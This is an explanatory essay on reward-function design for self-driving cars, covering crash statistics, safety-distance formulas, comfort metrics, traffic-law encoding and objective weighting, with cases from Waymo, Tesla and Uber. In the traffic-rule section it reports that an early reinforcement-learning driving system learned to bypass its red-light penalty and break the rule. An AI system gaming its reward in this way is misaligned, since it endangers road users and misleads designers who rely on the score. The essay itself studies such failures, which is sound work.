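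That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the fleet were about as deadly as human drivers, estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. The number of deaths comes from (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. The safer the car, the more miles it takes to measure its safety. Injuries and minor crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one could be sufficient.

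When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. That project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is almost exactly the best-case distance, but it does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says this would take a billion miles.

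### The robotaxi crash record

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, such as a car hitting the arm of a parking gate, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes. To make the data comparable, the researchers read the reports on 977 incidents and excluded those that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of the rest.

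They then compared Waymo's crashes over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's own published comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and also excludes freeways. The rates below are per million miles.

| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
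| Teoh and colleagues | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two comparisons agree closely on how much lower Waymo's injury rate is than that of human drivers, but not on the rates themselves. Waymo's estimate of the human rate is two and a half times the other estimate, partly because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, it is more than five times the other estimate (6.71 against 1.27). The designer of a reward function needs the human rate to set a penalty at the human level. Waymo's estimate implies that human drivers have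 an injury crash every 430,000 km, and the other implies every 1.1 million km.

Critics also object to the comparison group. Both studies use a human average that includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that this average shows how people do drive, not how well a person could drive. Waymo argues that the average is the right standard for judging whether its cars make the roads safer than they are now. It adds that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them.

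The campaign group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire vehicles instead. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Serious crashes are too rare to be strong evidence for either side. Waymo's figures imply about three in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had 58. Reclassifying a few crashes would change Waymo's rate several times over, though it would take dozens to raise it to the human benchmark.

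Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car had occupants. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars probably explain some of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments.

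An article in Bloomberg objects that self-driving cars make mistakes no human would, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that one has to compare how often this happens with how often the cars avoid mistakes that humans do make. That reply is correct for counting crashes.

These results may not hold for other companies or cities. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on only two Waymo crashes. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leaves no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

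### Severity and fault

A reward function with a single crash penalty deducts as much for a scratched bumper as for a death. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo analysed for severity, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Designers can use a scale of penalties, but they need to set it carefully. The 2018 reward function by Liang and colleagues, which Knox and colleagues audited, deducts 50 for hitting a tree or a pole and 100 for hitting either a vehicle or a pedestrian.

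LeTS-Drive's crash penalty rises with the square of the car's speed, as the energy of a collision does. The penalty is 1,500 at 1 metre per second and 100,500 at 10 metres per second. The car can measure its speed at the moment of impact, so this proxy for injury is available immediately. But the penalty is the same for hitting a wall and hitting a child at the same speed. The injuries themselves take longer to establish. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report describes someone as incapacitated or killed, and marks it "unknown" if the report has not arrived by the time Waymo publishes.

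An owner may lose far more from a crash than the injuries alone suggest. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public backlash from a crash could stop the whole industry. Two crashes have since each shut down the programme responsible, according to Teoh and colleagues. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

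It is also unclear whether a car should lose reward when someone else causes a crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, and in 28 of them it was standing still. Penalising the car for all of these adds noise, since the same driving would usually have ended safely. Waymo doesn't publish its own figures on fault, which it describes as a legal determination.

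Leaving out crashes that others cause would reduce the noise, but it would also leave out some crashes that the car could help prevent. A car that brakes hard for no good reason may get hit from behind, and the law often blames the driver behind, so the reward function would give the car no incentive to brake more smoothly. Waymo's record suggests that this could matter in practice. Its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which now make up about half of its total. In the smaller IIHS sample, the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes. Many of the drivers behind were probably not paying attention, and it isn't possible to tell from the data how many would have stopped in time behind a human. Counting every crash would at least reward the car for finding ways to avoid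 being hit.

### Miles per disengagement

Before robotaxis drove without anyone at the wheel, the usual public measure was miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is the automated system switching off or a safety driver taking over. When Knox and colleagues reviewed this measure in 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required testing companies to report it and to file a separate report for each collision. Disengagements are much more frequent than crashes, so miles per disengagement becomes informative after far fewer miles than a crash rate does.

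The main weakness of miles per disengagement is that it depends partly on the safety driver. Suppose a system makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles, each of which would cause a crash. A nervous safety driver disengages the system 100 times and prevents all ten crashes, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement and no crashes. A relaxed driver disengages it five times and prevents five crashes, which gives 20,000 miles per disengagement and 20,000 miles per crash. The software is identical, but the relaxed driver's company appears twenty times better on miles per disengagement and far worse on miles per crash. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest reading the two measures together.

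The takeover count also doesn't account for how difficult the roads were, which version of the software was driving, or how bad the outcome would have been without the takeover. A company can improve its figure just by testing on quiet roads. The measure loses most of its use for driverless cars, which have nobody aboard to take over.

### Measuring danger before a crash

Designers can also score how close the car comes to crashing. The simplest such measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. The car can calculate this at every step, so it provides feedback much more often than crashes, which are rare.

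But time to collision assumes that both vehicles will keep their present speeds. If one car follows 5 metres behind another and both are travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. The rear car is still in serious danger, because it could not stop in time if the front car braked hard.

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers this case by assuming that the car in front might brake hard at any moment. It sets a minimum gap for the car behind:

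safe gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car takes t seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The front car might brake at up to B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

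For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres. The formula is exact, but how cautious the gap is depends on the assumed values. Mobileye wants regulators to choose these values because they determine the balance between safety and usefulness.

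Mobileye says that a car that keeps these distances, and responds properly when another road user breaks them, will never cause an accident. The guarantee does not cover accidents that others cause. It also depends on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly, because the car cannot reliably keep a safe distance from a vehicle its sensors miss.

Mobileye handles perception errors separately, with one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (laser ranging). If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss an object is the product of their separate chances. Two systems that each miss one object in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million. Mobileye could then test each system against the one-in-10,000 target, which requires much less data than testing the combination. This saving depends on the failures being independent, but heavy rain or an unusual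 object might cause both systems to fail at once.

Waymo's substitute is the Reference Driver (ReD), a simulated human driver meant to represent a careful and competent person. Waymo developed it with the Delft University of Technology and introduced it in June 2026. The company's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger, and mainly predicts when that driver would react. ReD also models how the driver revises their beliefs about what others will do, and whether they brake, swerve or do both. It treats driving as an attempt to minimise surprise, an idea from neuroscience. Waymo can put ReD and its own software in the same simulated conflict and compare the results.

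This gets around the lack of mileage data on sober, attentive drivers, and because the process is automatic, Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. But the standard depends on the model's accuracy, so if ReD reacts more slowly than a careful person would, Waymo's software will look better than it is. The company has released the code for research, so outsiders can check the model.

A comparison in simulated conflicts also can't show how often each driver would get into a conflict on the road. Suppose a car crashes in 1% of its conflicts and a careful person crashes in 2%. If the car gets into three times as many conflicts per kilometre, it will crash 1.5 times as often as the person. ReD can model a driver who anticipates a conflict and avoids it, which should help with scenarios that start early enough. But measuring how often those scenarios occur requires driving on real roads.

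## Comfort, traffic law and other road users

A car can finish a trip without crashing and still make its passenger sick, roll through a stop sign and delay an ambulance. Its sensors record the lurching, its speed at the stop line and the ambulance's siren. But passengers can feel ill even when the car doesn't lurch, and the sensors don't record how the delay affected the patient in the ambulance.

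### Acceleration, jerk and comfort

Acceleration is the rate at which a car's velocity changes, in metres per second squared (m/s²). A car that slows from 10 to 8 metres per second over one second is braking at 2 m/s², and its passengers feel a steady push forwards. Jerk is the rate at which the acceleration itself changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³):

jerk at step t = (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) / Δt

Here a is the acceleration and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. A driver who goes from no braking to braking at 3 m/s² in half a second produces a jerk of −6 m/s³. Reaching the same braking over three seconds produces a jerk of −1 m/s³ and gives passengers time to brace.

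The car can calculate both acceleration and jerk at every step, though jerk is noisier because it depends on the difference between two readings. Suppose an accelerometer takes ten readings a second, each wrong by up to 0.1 m/s². Error alone can then make two consecutive readings differ by 0.2 m/s², which looks like a jerk of 2 m/s³. Smoothing the readings reduces this noise but also hides some of the short jolts that passengers notice.

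nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software that the developer Motional introduced in 2021, counts a simulated drive as comfortable only if the car stays within a set of limits throughout. They include:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Jerk in all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ |

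These limits are loose. A car that braked at 4.05 m/s² at every red light, stopping from 50 km/h in about 3.4 seconds and 24 metres, would still pass. Motional took the limits from recordings of human drivers, so they reflect how abruptly people sometimes drive, which may be much more abruptly than passengers like.

A car can also make people ill while staying far inside the limits. Motion sickness comes mainly from slow, repeated movement, with a cycle of around five seconds. If a car repeatedly accelerates and brakes at up to 1 m/s² on that cycle, its jerk never exceeds about 1.3 m/s³, so the whole trip would count as comfortable under the benchmark.

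Abouelazm and colleagues found no established comfort standard suited to a reward function. The main industry standard measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine, and its results depend on the passenger's age and height and on the length of exposure. These factors vary in a robotaxi, which changes passengers many times a day and often carries none. The most complete definition of driving comfort they found combines right of way with acceleration and jerk, both forwards and sideways. None of the reward functions they reviewed included all of these factors, and only one accounted for the gap to the car in front.

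That gap matters because comfort includes feeling safe, which depends on what passengers see as well as how the car moves. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary queue. To stop in time, it must start braking 56 metres away at 2 m/s², or 28 metres away at 4 m/s². Both stops are within the benchmark's braking limit, but with the later one the passenger spends nearly two more seconds heading towards the queue at full speed, with no sign that the car has detected it.

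Time to collision is an imperfect measure of this fear because it gets short in gentle stops as well as late ones. If the car comes to rest 2 metres behind the queue, its time to collision falls as low as 1.0 second in a late stop at 4 m/s² and 1.4 seconds in a gentle stop at 2 m/s². *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* penalises anything under 2 seconds, using the logarithm of the ratio of the time to 2 seconds. The peak penalty is twice as large for the late stop as for the gentle one. The late stop should get the larger penalty, but the gentle stop is penalised too, even though it probably frightened nobody.

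The car could also reduce the passenger's fear by showing the queue on a screen as soon as the car detected it. The passenger would then know that the car had seen the queue, but every measure of the car's motion would stay the same.

### Faster or gentler on request

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* has separate reward formulas for fast and comfortable rides, so it is easy to calculate how much a passenger's request changes the reward. Once a second, the simulated car can change speed by up to 3 metres per second. In comfort mode, the formula squares the jerk and deducts the result. Going straight from a steady speed to full braking gives a jerk of −3 and loses 9 points, while building up to full braking over three seconds loses 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Driving at the speed limit earns 1.5 points a second in this mode, so the sudden brake cancels out six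 seconds of driving at the limit and the gradual one cancels out two. In fast mode, neither way of braking loses points for jerk, and driving at the limit earns 3 points a second.

Both modes also reward the car for following other vehicles at the distance people usually keep. The researchers fitted a curve to 1,341 episodes of recorded human driving, and it peaks when the car is about 1.3 seconds behind the vehicle in front. Dropping back to 3 seconds lowers the reward by about 1.7 points a second in fast mode and half that in comfort mode. Comfort mode therefore still rewards the car for closing the gap, although a nervous passenger who asked for a gentle ride would probably prefer to stay 3 seconds behind.

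When a passenger asks the car to stop, a separate reward formula replaces the usual one. It rewards standing still, heavily penalizes keeping speed or accelerating, and neither rewards nor penalizes braking, however hard. It has no term for jerk or crashes, so the car scores highest by braking as hard as it can, even with a truck close behind. That might be right if the car is on fire, but it is a poor response to a passenger who just wants to get out.

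### Braking, false alarms and the Tempe crash

Two of the reward functions that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed penalise hard braking as uncomfortable. The researchers say this penalty could conflict with safety. Uber made a similar trade-off in its test cars, though mainly to avoid false alarms rather than for comfort.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

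The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a crash only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or with a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Uber worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist, so it had programmed a one-second delay for the software to check the hazard or the safety driver to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. When the delay ended, only 0.2 seconds remained before the impact, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

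Braking at 7 m/s² for the full 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by about 19 mph. The car would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but at around 25 mph, a speed at which pedestrians are much more likely to survive. Uber also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off while Uber's software was driving. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can get hit from behind. The difficulty is deciding how heavily to penalize needless braking relative to crashes. Suppose only one alarm in a thousand is real, and the car loses 10 points each time it brakes hard needlessly. If it brakes for every alarm, it loses 9,990 points for each crash it prevents. It would therefore score higher by ignoring the alarms if the crash penalty were 900 points, but by braking if the penalty were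 8 million.

### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

Traffic law looks easier to score than comfort because legislators have already written it down. The speed limit needs only a speedometer and a map. In fast mode, the passenger-directed system's formula for it is:

speed reward = 3 × speed / limit, if the speed is at or below the limit

speed reward = −P, if the speed is above the limit

P is a fixed penalty. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car gets 2.94 points at 49 km/h and loses P at 51. It also loses P at 90, so this term rewards a speeding car for slowing down only if it slows all the way to the limit.

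The map must also have the speed limit that applies at that moment. In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a complaint about "active" school zones, where a lower limit applies only at certain times. The petitioner sent three videos, and the file lists no crashes.

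Many rules are about the order of events. A stop sign requires the car's speed to reach zero at some moment before it crosses the line, so no single reading can show a violation. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation that adds terms like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Texas law, for instance, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. A rough version is:

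always: if a stopped bus ahead has its signals on, do not pass it until the signals are off

A computer can check the school-bus rule against a recorded drive if something else has already established whether a vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A fuller version of the rule would also include exceptions, such as the one for traffic on the far side of a divided road.

Turning the check into a reward can introduce loopholes. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* reports that an early version of its passenger-directed system penalized the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light. The car stopped too early when this distance was long, but with a shorter distance it learned to bypass the penalty and break the rule. The researchers solved this by placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line whenever the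 light was yellow or red. The car already knew how to stop behind other vehicles, so it stopped at the line.

Their final formula still penalises a needless stop as much as running a red light, to keep the car from being too cautious. This does no harm in their simulator, where the car always knows the colour of the light. On a real road, a car that was only 30% sure the light was red would score higher on average by driving through.

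### What breaking a law costs

Even after detecting that a car broke a rule, a reward designer must decide how many points to deduct. Knox and colleagues considered using the legal penalties but found that they come in different units. A fine is in dollars, dealing with police and courts takes hours, and a serious offence might mean time in prison. There is no obvious way to convert between these units, and prison time means little for a car with no driver.

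Legal penalties also leave out the cost to everyone else, including the police. A designer could add that cost, but might then count the same injury twice, once as lawbreaking and once as a crash. The researchers point out that someone would also have to encode the laws and penalties of every region where the car drives.

Fines by themselves are a poor guide to harm. Texas fines drivers $500 to $1,250 for a first offence of illegally passing a school bus. If the authorities catch one offence in 50, the average fine per offence is $10 to $25, which might not outweigh the car's reward for saving time. Deducting points for every violation, caught or not, would fix this, but the car would have to detect its own violations.

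### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla wrote a precise rule for stop signs that differed from the law. In October 2020 it released a feature that let cars with its Full Self-Driving Beta software roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could do this only if the driver had switched the feature on, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

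The conditions are a reasonable attempt to capture the purpose of a stop sign, and many human drivers roll through under much weaker ones. But if the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², rolling through at 5.6 mph saves only about 1.25 seconds compared with stopping and setting off at once. If a minute is worth one point and the crash penalty is 8 million points, that saving is worthwhile only if rolling through adds less than one crash in about 400 million stops.

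Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths from the rolling-stop feature, but this is far from enough to show that the risk was below one crash per 400 million rolling stops. By the rule of three, that would take 1.2 billion rolling stops without a crash. Even if each of the 53,822 recalled cars had made ten a day for the full 15 months, the total would be about 250 million.

NHTSA objected to Tesla's rolling-stop feature because failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. The agency met with Tesla twice in January 2022, and the day after the second meeting Tesla decided to recall the software and disable the feature. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), a copy of the recall data, gives a completion rate of 100%.

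The feature is gone, but Tesla's problems with traffic law have continued. In February 2023 it recalled all 362,758 cars that had the beta software, and regulators again listed incomplete stops among their examples (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 NHTSA opened a wider investigation, covering 2.88 million Teslas. The agency had 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Unlike the rolling stop, these violations appear to have been unintended.

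### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rule partly because Waymo had designed their software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus in autumn 2025, but their software determined that they were blocking it, so they drove on while its lights were still flashing.

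Waymo's software already took priority vehicles into account, but an August release changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars then began to judge wrongly that they were blocking buses. A test of the older software would not have revealed the conflict between the two rules, because it appeared only when the predictions changed.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. Between November 5 and 17, it updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way.

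Violations continued after the update. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on the morning of January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

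Even a perfect formula for the law would not have helped here, because under the assistant's answer the rule about buses no longer applied, and the car's own check would have found nothing wrong. Video evidence showed otherwise. The bus carried cameras for recording vehicles that pass its stop arms, so compliance could be measured from the bus rather than from the car.

The NTSB later added an incident on March 25 to its investigation, Audacy reported. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools have documented six. In one Austin case, the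 car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. This is consistent with most of the incidents coming after the update, since they may have occurred between November and March. The lack of citations is encouraging but not conclusive, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. The counts also leave out the stopped buses that the cars handled correctly, so they can't give a failure rate.

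### The duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, proposes a way to decide when a car may break a traffic rule without setting a reward penalty for each violation. Working with Ford, he and his collaborators studied court decisions and jury instructions as well as the traffic code. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says that drivers owe a duty of care to everyone else on the road, and that they meet it by following traffic law "except when necessary to avoid a collision".

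Gerdes gives the example of a car that crosses a double yellow line, with no oncoming traffic, to avoid hitting a cyclist. The car may have violated the traffic code, but he argues that it has not broken the law, because it did what was necessary and endangered nobody else. Many reward functions would count this as bad driving. Knox and colleagues found two in their audit that penalise any overlap with the opposite lane, and that penalty is the same whether the car is avoiding a cyclist or drifting out of its lane.

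The duty also covers people who break the rules. If a driver runs a red light in front of the car, the car must do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them, but it must not swerve into someone who was driving lawfully. Gerdes offers this as an answer to the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to kill one person to save five. The car doesn't compare the numbers of people it might injure. Gerdes doubts any car could make that calculation reliably in the time available, because nobody can predict how a particular impact will turn out.

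The proposal would not let the car roll through an empty intersection or move off to clear the way for a school bus, because neither avoids a collision. Gerdes also rejects speeding to keep up with other traffic because he sees no legal basis for it, though some developers defend the practice as natural driving.

The exception for avoiding collisions may be too narrow. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, and the car has no room to pull aside but could let the ambulance past by edging over the stop line. Waiting would cause no collision, so on a strict reading the car should stay where it is, yet most people would want it to move. The same problem arises when a broken-down truck blocks a road with a double yellow line and the traffic code has no exception for obstructions.

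Gerdes says the duty comes down to a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. He compares these rules to RSS, and as with RSS, someone still has to choose the numbers.

### People and places outside the car

The delay to an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi is one of the easier effects on others to measure, because the car can detect the siren and count the seconds until it moves out of the way. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its way. But a ten-second delay might make no difference to one patient and a great deal to another, and the car doesn't receive that information. A designer could deduct a large amount for every second, but Waymo's school-bus recall shows the risk of penalizing delay too heavily, since its cars drove past school buses to avoid holding anyone up.

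Congestion is harder to measure from inside the car. If a car hesitates at a busy junction and delays 30 vehicles behind it by ten seconds each, their occupants lose five minutes in total, while the car's own travel time rises by only ten seconds. Its sensors may detect a few of the delayed vehicles, but not the rest of the queue. Displaced traffic is also hard to measure from inside one car. A shortcut down a residential street saves one car a minute and disturbs hardly anyone, but if a whole fleet takes it, the residents have heavy traffic outside their homes.

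*Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (Gilbert, 2021) cites research which found that the default ways of routing self-driving cars will cause large-scale congestion, and that coordinated cars can damp the stop-and-go waves that form in heavy traffic. Gilbert argues that designers should measure such effects and optimise for them, and he sketches proxies for several kinds of wider impact. The table gives a short-term example of each, with the data it would need.

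| Impact | Proxy | Data needed | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to food, jobs and schools | Households that would choose a good food shop over a closer, worse one | Where people live and shop | City planners |
| Pollution | People near the exhaust, with closer people counting for more | Where people are, minute by minute | Environmental and health agencies |
| Community life | Shops a pedestrian reaches in an open-air market while pausing for cars | Pedestrian movements | The city and market traders |
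| Roads | Potholes or near-collisions on each stretch of road | Road condition over time | Road authorities and the fleet |
| Local business | Trips to a shop that customers would think worth the time | Customers' other options | Businesses, through surveys |

Gilbert's sixth category is traffic law, which he treats mainly as something cities could change, for example by adding pick-up points or new lanes.

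His pollution proxy penalises the car every second for each person nearby, in proportion to one divided by the square of that person's distance from the car. Suppose a shopping street has 30 people about 5 metres from the car, and driving along it takes a minute. The penalty is 30/25 × 60 = 72. A bypass with 200 people about 50 metres away takes three minutes, and the penalty is 200/2,500 × 180 = 14.4. The car would take the bypass, even if the longer drive released more carbon dioxide. The formula leaves out wind, and an electric robotaxi has no exhaust pipe, so a designer would have to refit the formula to tyre and brake dust.

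To account for carbon dioxide, Gilbert adds up the lengths of all the trips people decide to take. A person takes a trip if it is worth at least as much to them as the fare plus the cost of their time. Suppose a trip is worth $12, the fare is $8 and the ride takes 20 minutes. If each minute costs the passenger 40 cents, the total is $16 and they stay at home. If the car is smooth enough to work or sleep in, each minute might cost them only 15 cents. The total then falls to $11, so they take the trip and add a car to the road.

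Making the car more comfortable can therefore make things worse for people outside it. *Socioeconomic Impact of Emerging Mobility Markets and Implementation Strategies* (2020) predicts a rebound effect in which comfort and convenience lead people to travel more often. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) also warns that privately owned self-driving cars could increase trips and energy use, because sitting in traffic would no longer waste the driver's time. Both are forecasts, and the size of the effect depends on how much less of a burden people find time spent in the car.

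Gilbert accepts that his models are crude but argues that a simple proxy is better than ignoring an effect entirely. This argument is plausible when the proxy is used to measure a fleet, but less so when it is used to optimise one. For example, he concedes that a system could raise its score on access to good food by making bad food very difficult to reach. His road-wear model has a subtler problem, because if every car takes the road in best condition, wear spreads evenly across the network and all the roads need repair at the same time.

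Choosing among these measures is also partly political, as *Assured Autonomy* points out. A route that helps one shopping street may take customers from another, and a car company has no particular authority to choose between them. Gilbert divides the work among designers, who decide what to include in the model, transport planners, who watch how the cars affect the rest of the system, and public utilities commissions, which regulate the service over time.

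Even with everyone's cooperation, a single car could not use most of these measures as a reward. Its cameras can count potholes and some pedestrians, but they can't show whether the passenger would otherwise have stayed home, or whether a shop closed because customers found it hard to reach. A city could estimate effects like these by having a fleet change its routing on alternate weeks and comparing the results. But that would produce one number for thousands of trips, weeks after they ended, with no way to divide it among the turns each car took.

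## Combining several objectives into one score

A car that maximises a reward function has to turn minutes, crashes, jerk and traffic violations into a single number. The usual method is a weighted sum. The designer multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × jerk − w₃ × distance from the lane's centre

The weights determine how the car resolves every conflict between the objectives. If a kilometre of progress earns 1 point and a hard brake loses half a point, the car will accept up to two hard brakes to travel one more kilometre.

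### Where weighted sums go wrong

To choose weights, a designer needs to convert all the measurements into a common unit. Knox and colleagues point out that there is often no obvious conversion, and suspect that this is partly why designers set weights by trial and error. The length of the simulator's time step can also change a weight's effect. If a formula deducts 0.01 points for every step the car spends off-centre and 55 points for a crash, a 20-minute drive off-centre loses 120 points at ten steps a second, more than twice the crash penalty. At five steps a second it loses 60, only slightly more than a crash. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail fully stated its reward function, step length, discounting and conditions for ending a drive, so readers of the other nine could not have worked out what the weights meant.

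Even with a common unit, some compromises can never get the highest weighted sum. Suppose a car can drive a route in three ways, with marks out of ten for speed and comfort. The fast way gets (10, 0), the gentle way (0, 10) and the balanced way (4, 4). If speed has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the balanced way never has the highest total, although many passengers would choose it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. If the best available trade-offs lie along a curve, no weights give the highest total to a point where the curve bends inwards.

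How much this matters depends on whether the owner cares about each drive or only about the average. A car that chose between the fast and gentle drives by coin toss would average 5 for both speed and comfort, which beats the balanced drive. A taxi company judging by monthly averages might be satisfied, but every passenger would have had a ride that scored zero on either speed or comfort.

Vamplew and colleagues were replying to "Reward is Enough", which argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. The three drives are an argument against adding the marks, but not against using a single number. Scoring each drive by its lower mark gives 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced drive wins.

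Vamplew and colleagues would rather keep the objectives separate while the car learns, so that it can adapt quickly when priorities change. Knox and colleagues give the example of fuel, whose price changes often. A car that learned about fuel use separately could give it more weight when the price rose, without relearning to drive. Someone would still have to choose the weights, or some other rule, before each drive.

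### Putting a price on everything

Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. The return for a drive would be the change it causes in expected net profit, added up over everyone it affects. Where an outcome has no market price, the designer would estimate what people would pay for it. The researchers knew of nobody who had used such a formula as the objective for a self-driving car.

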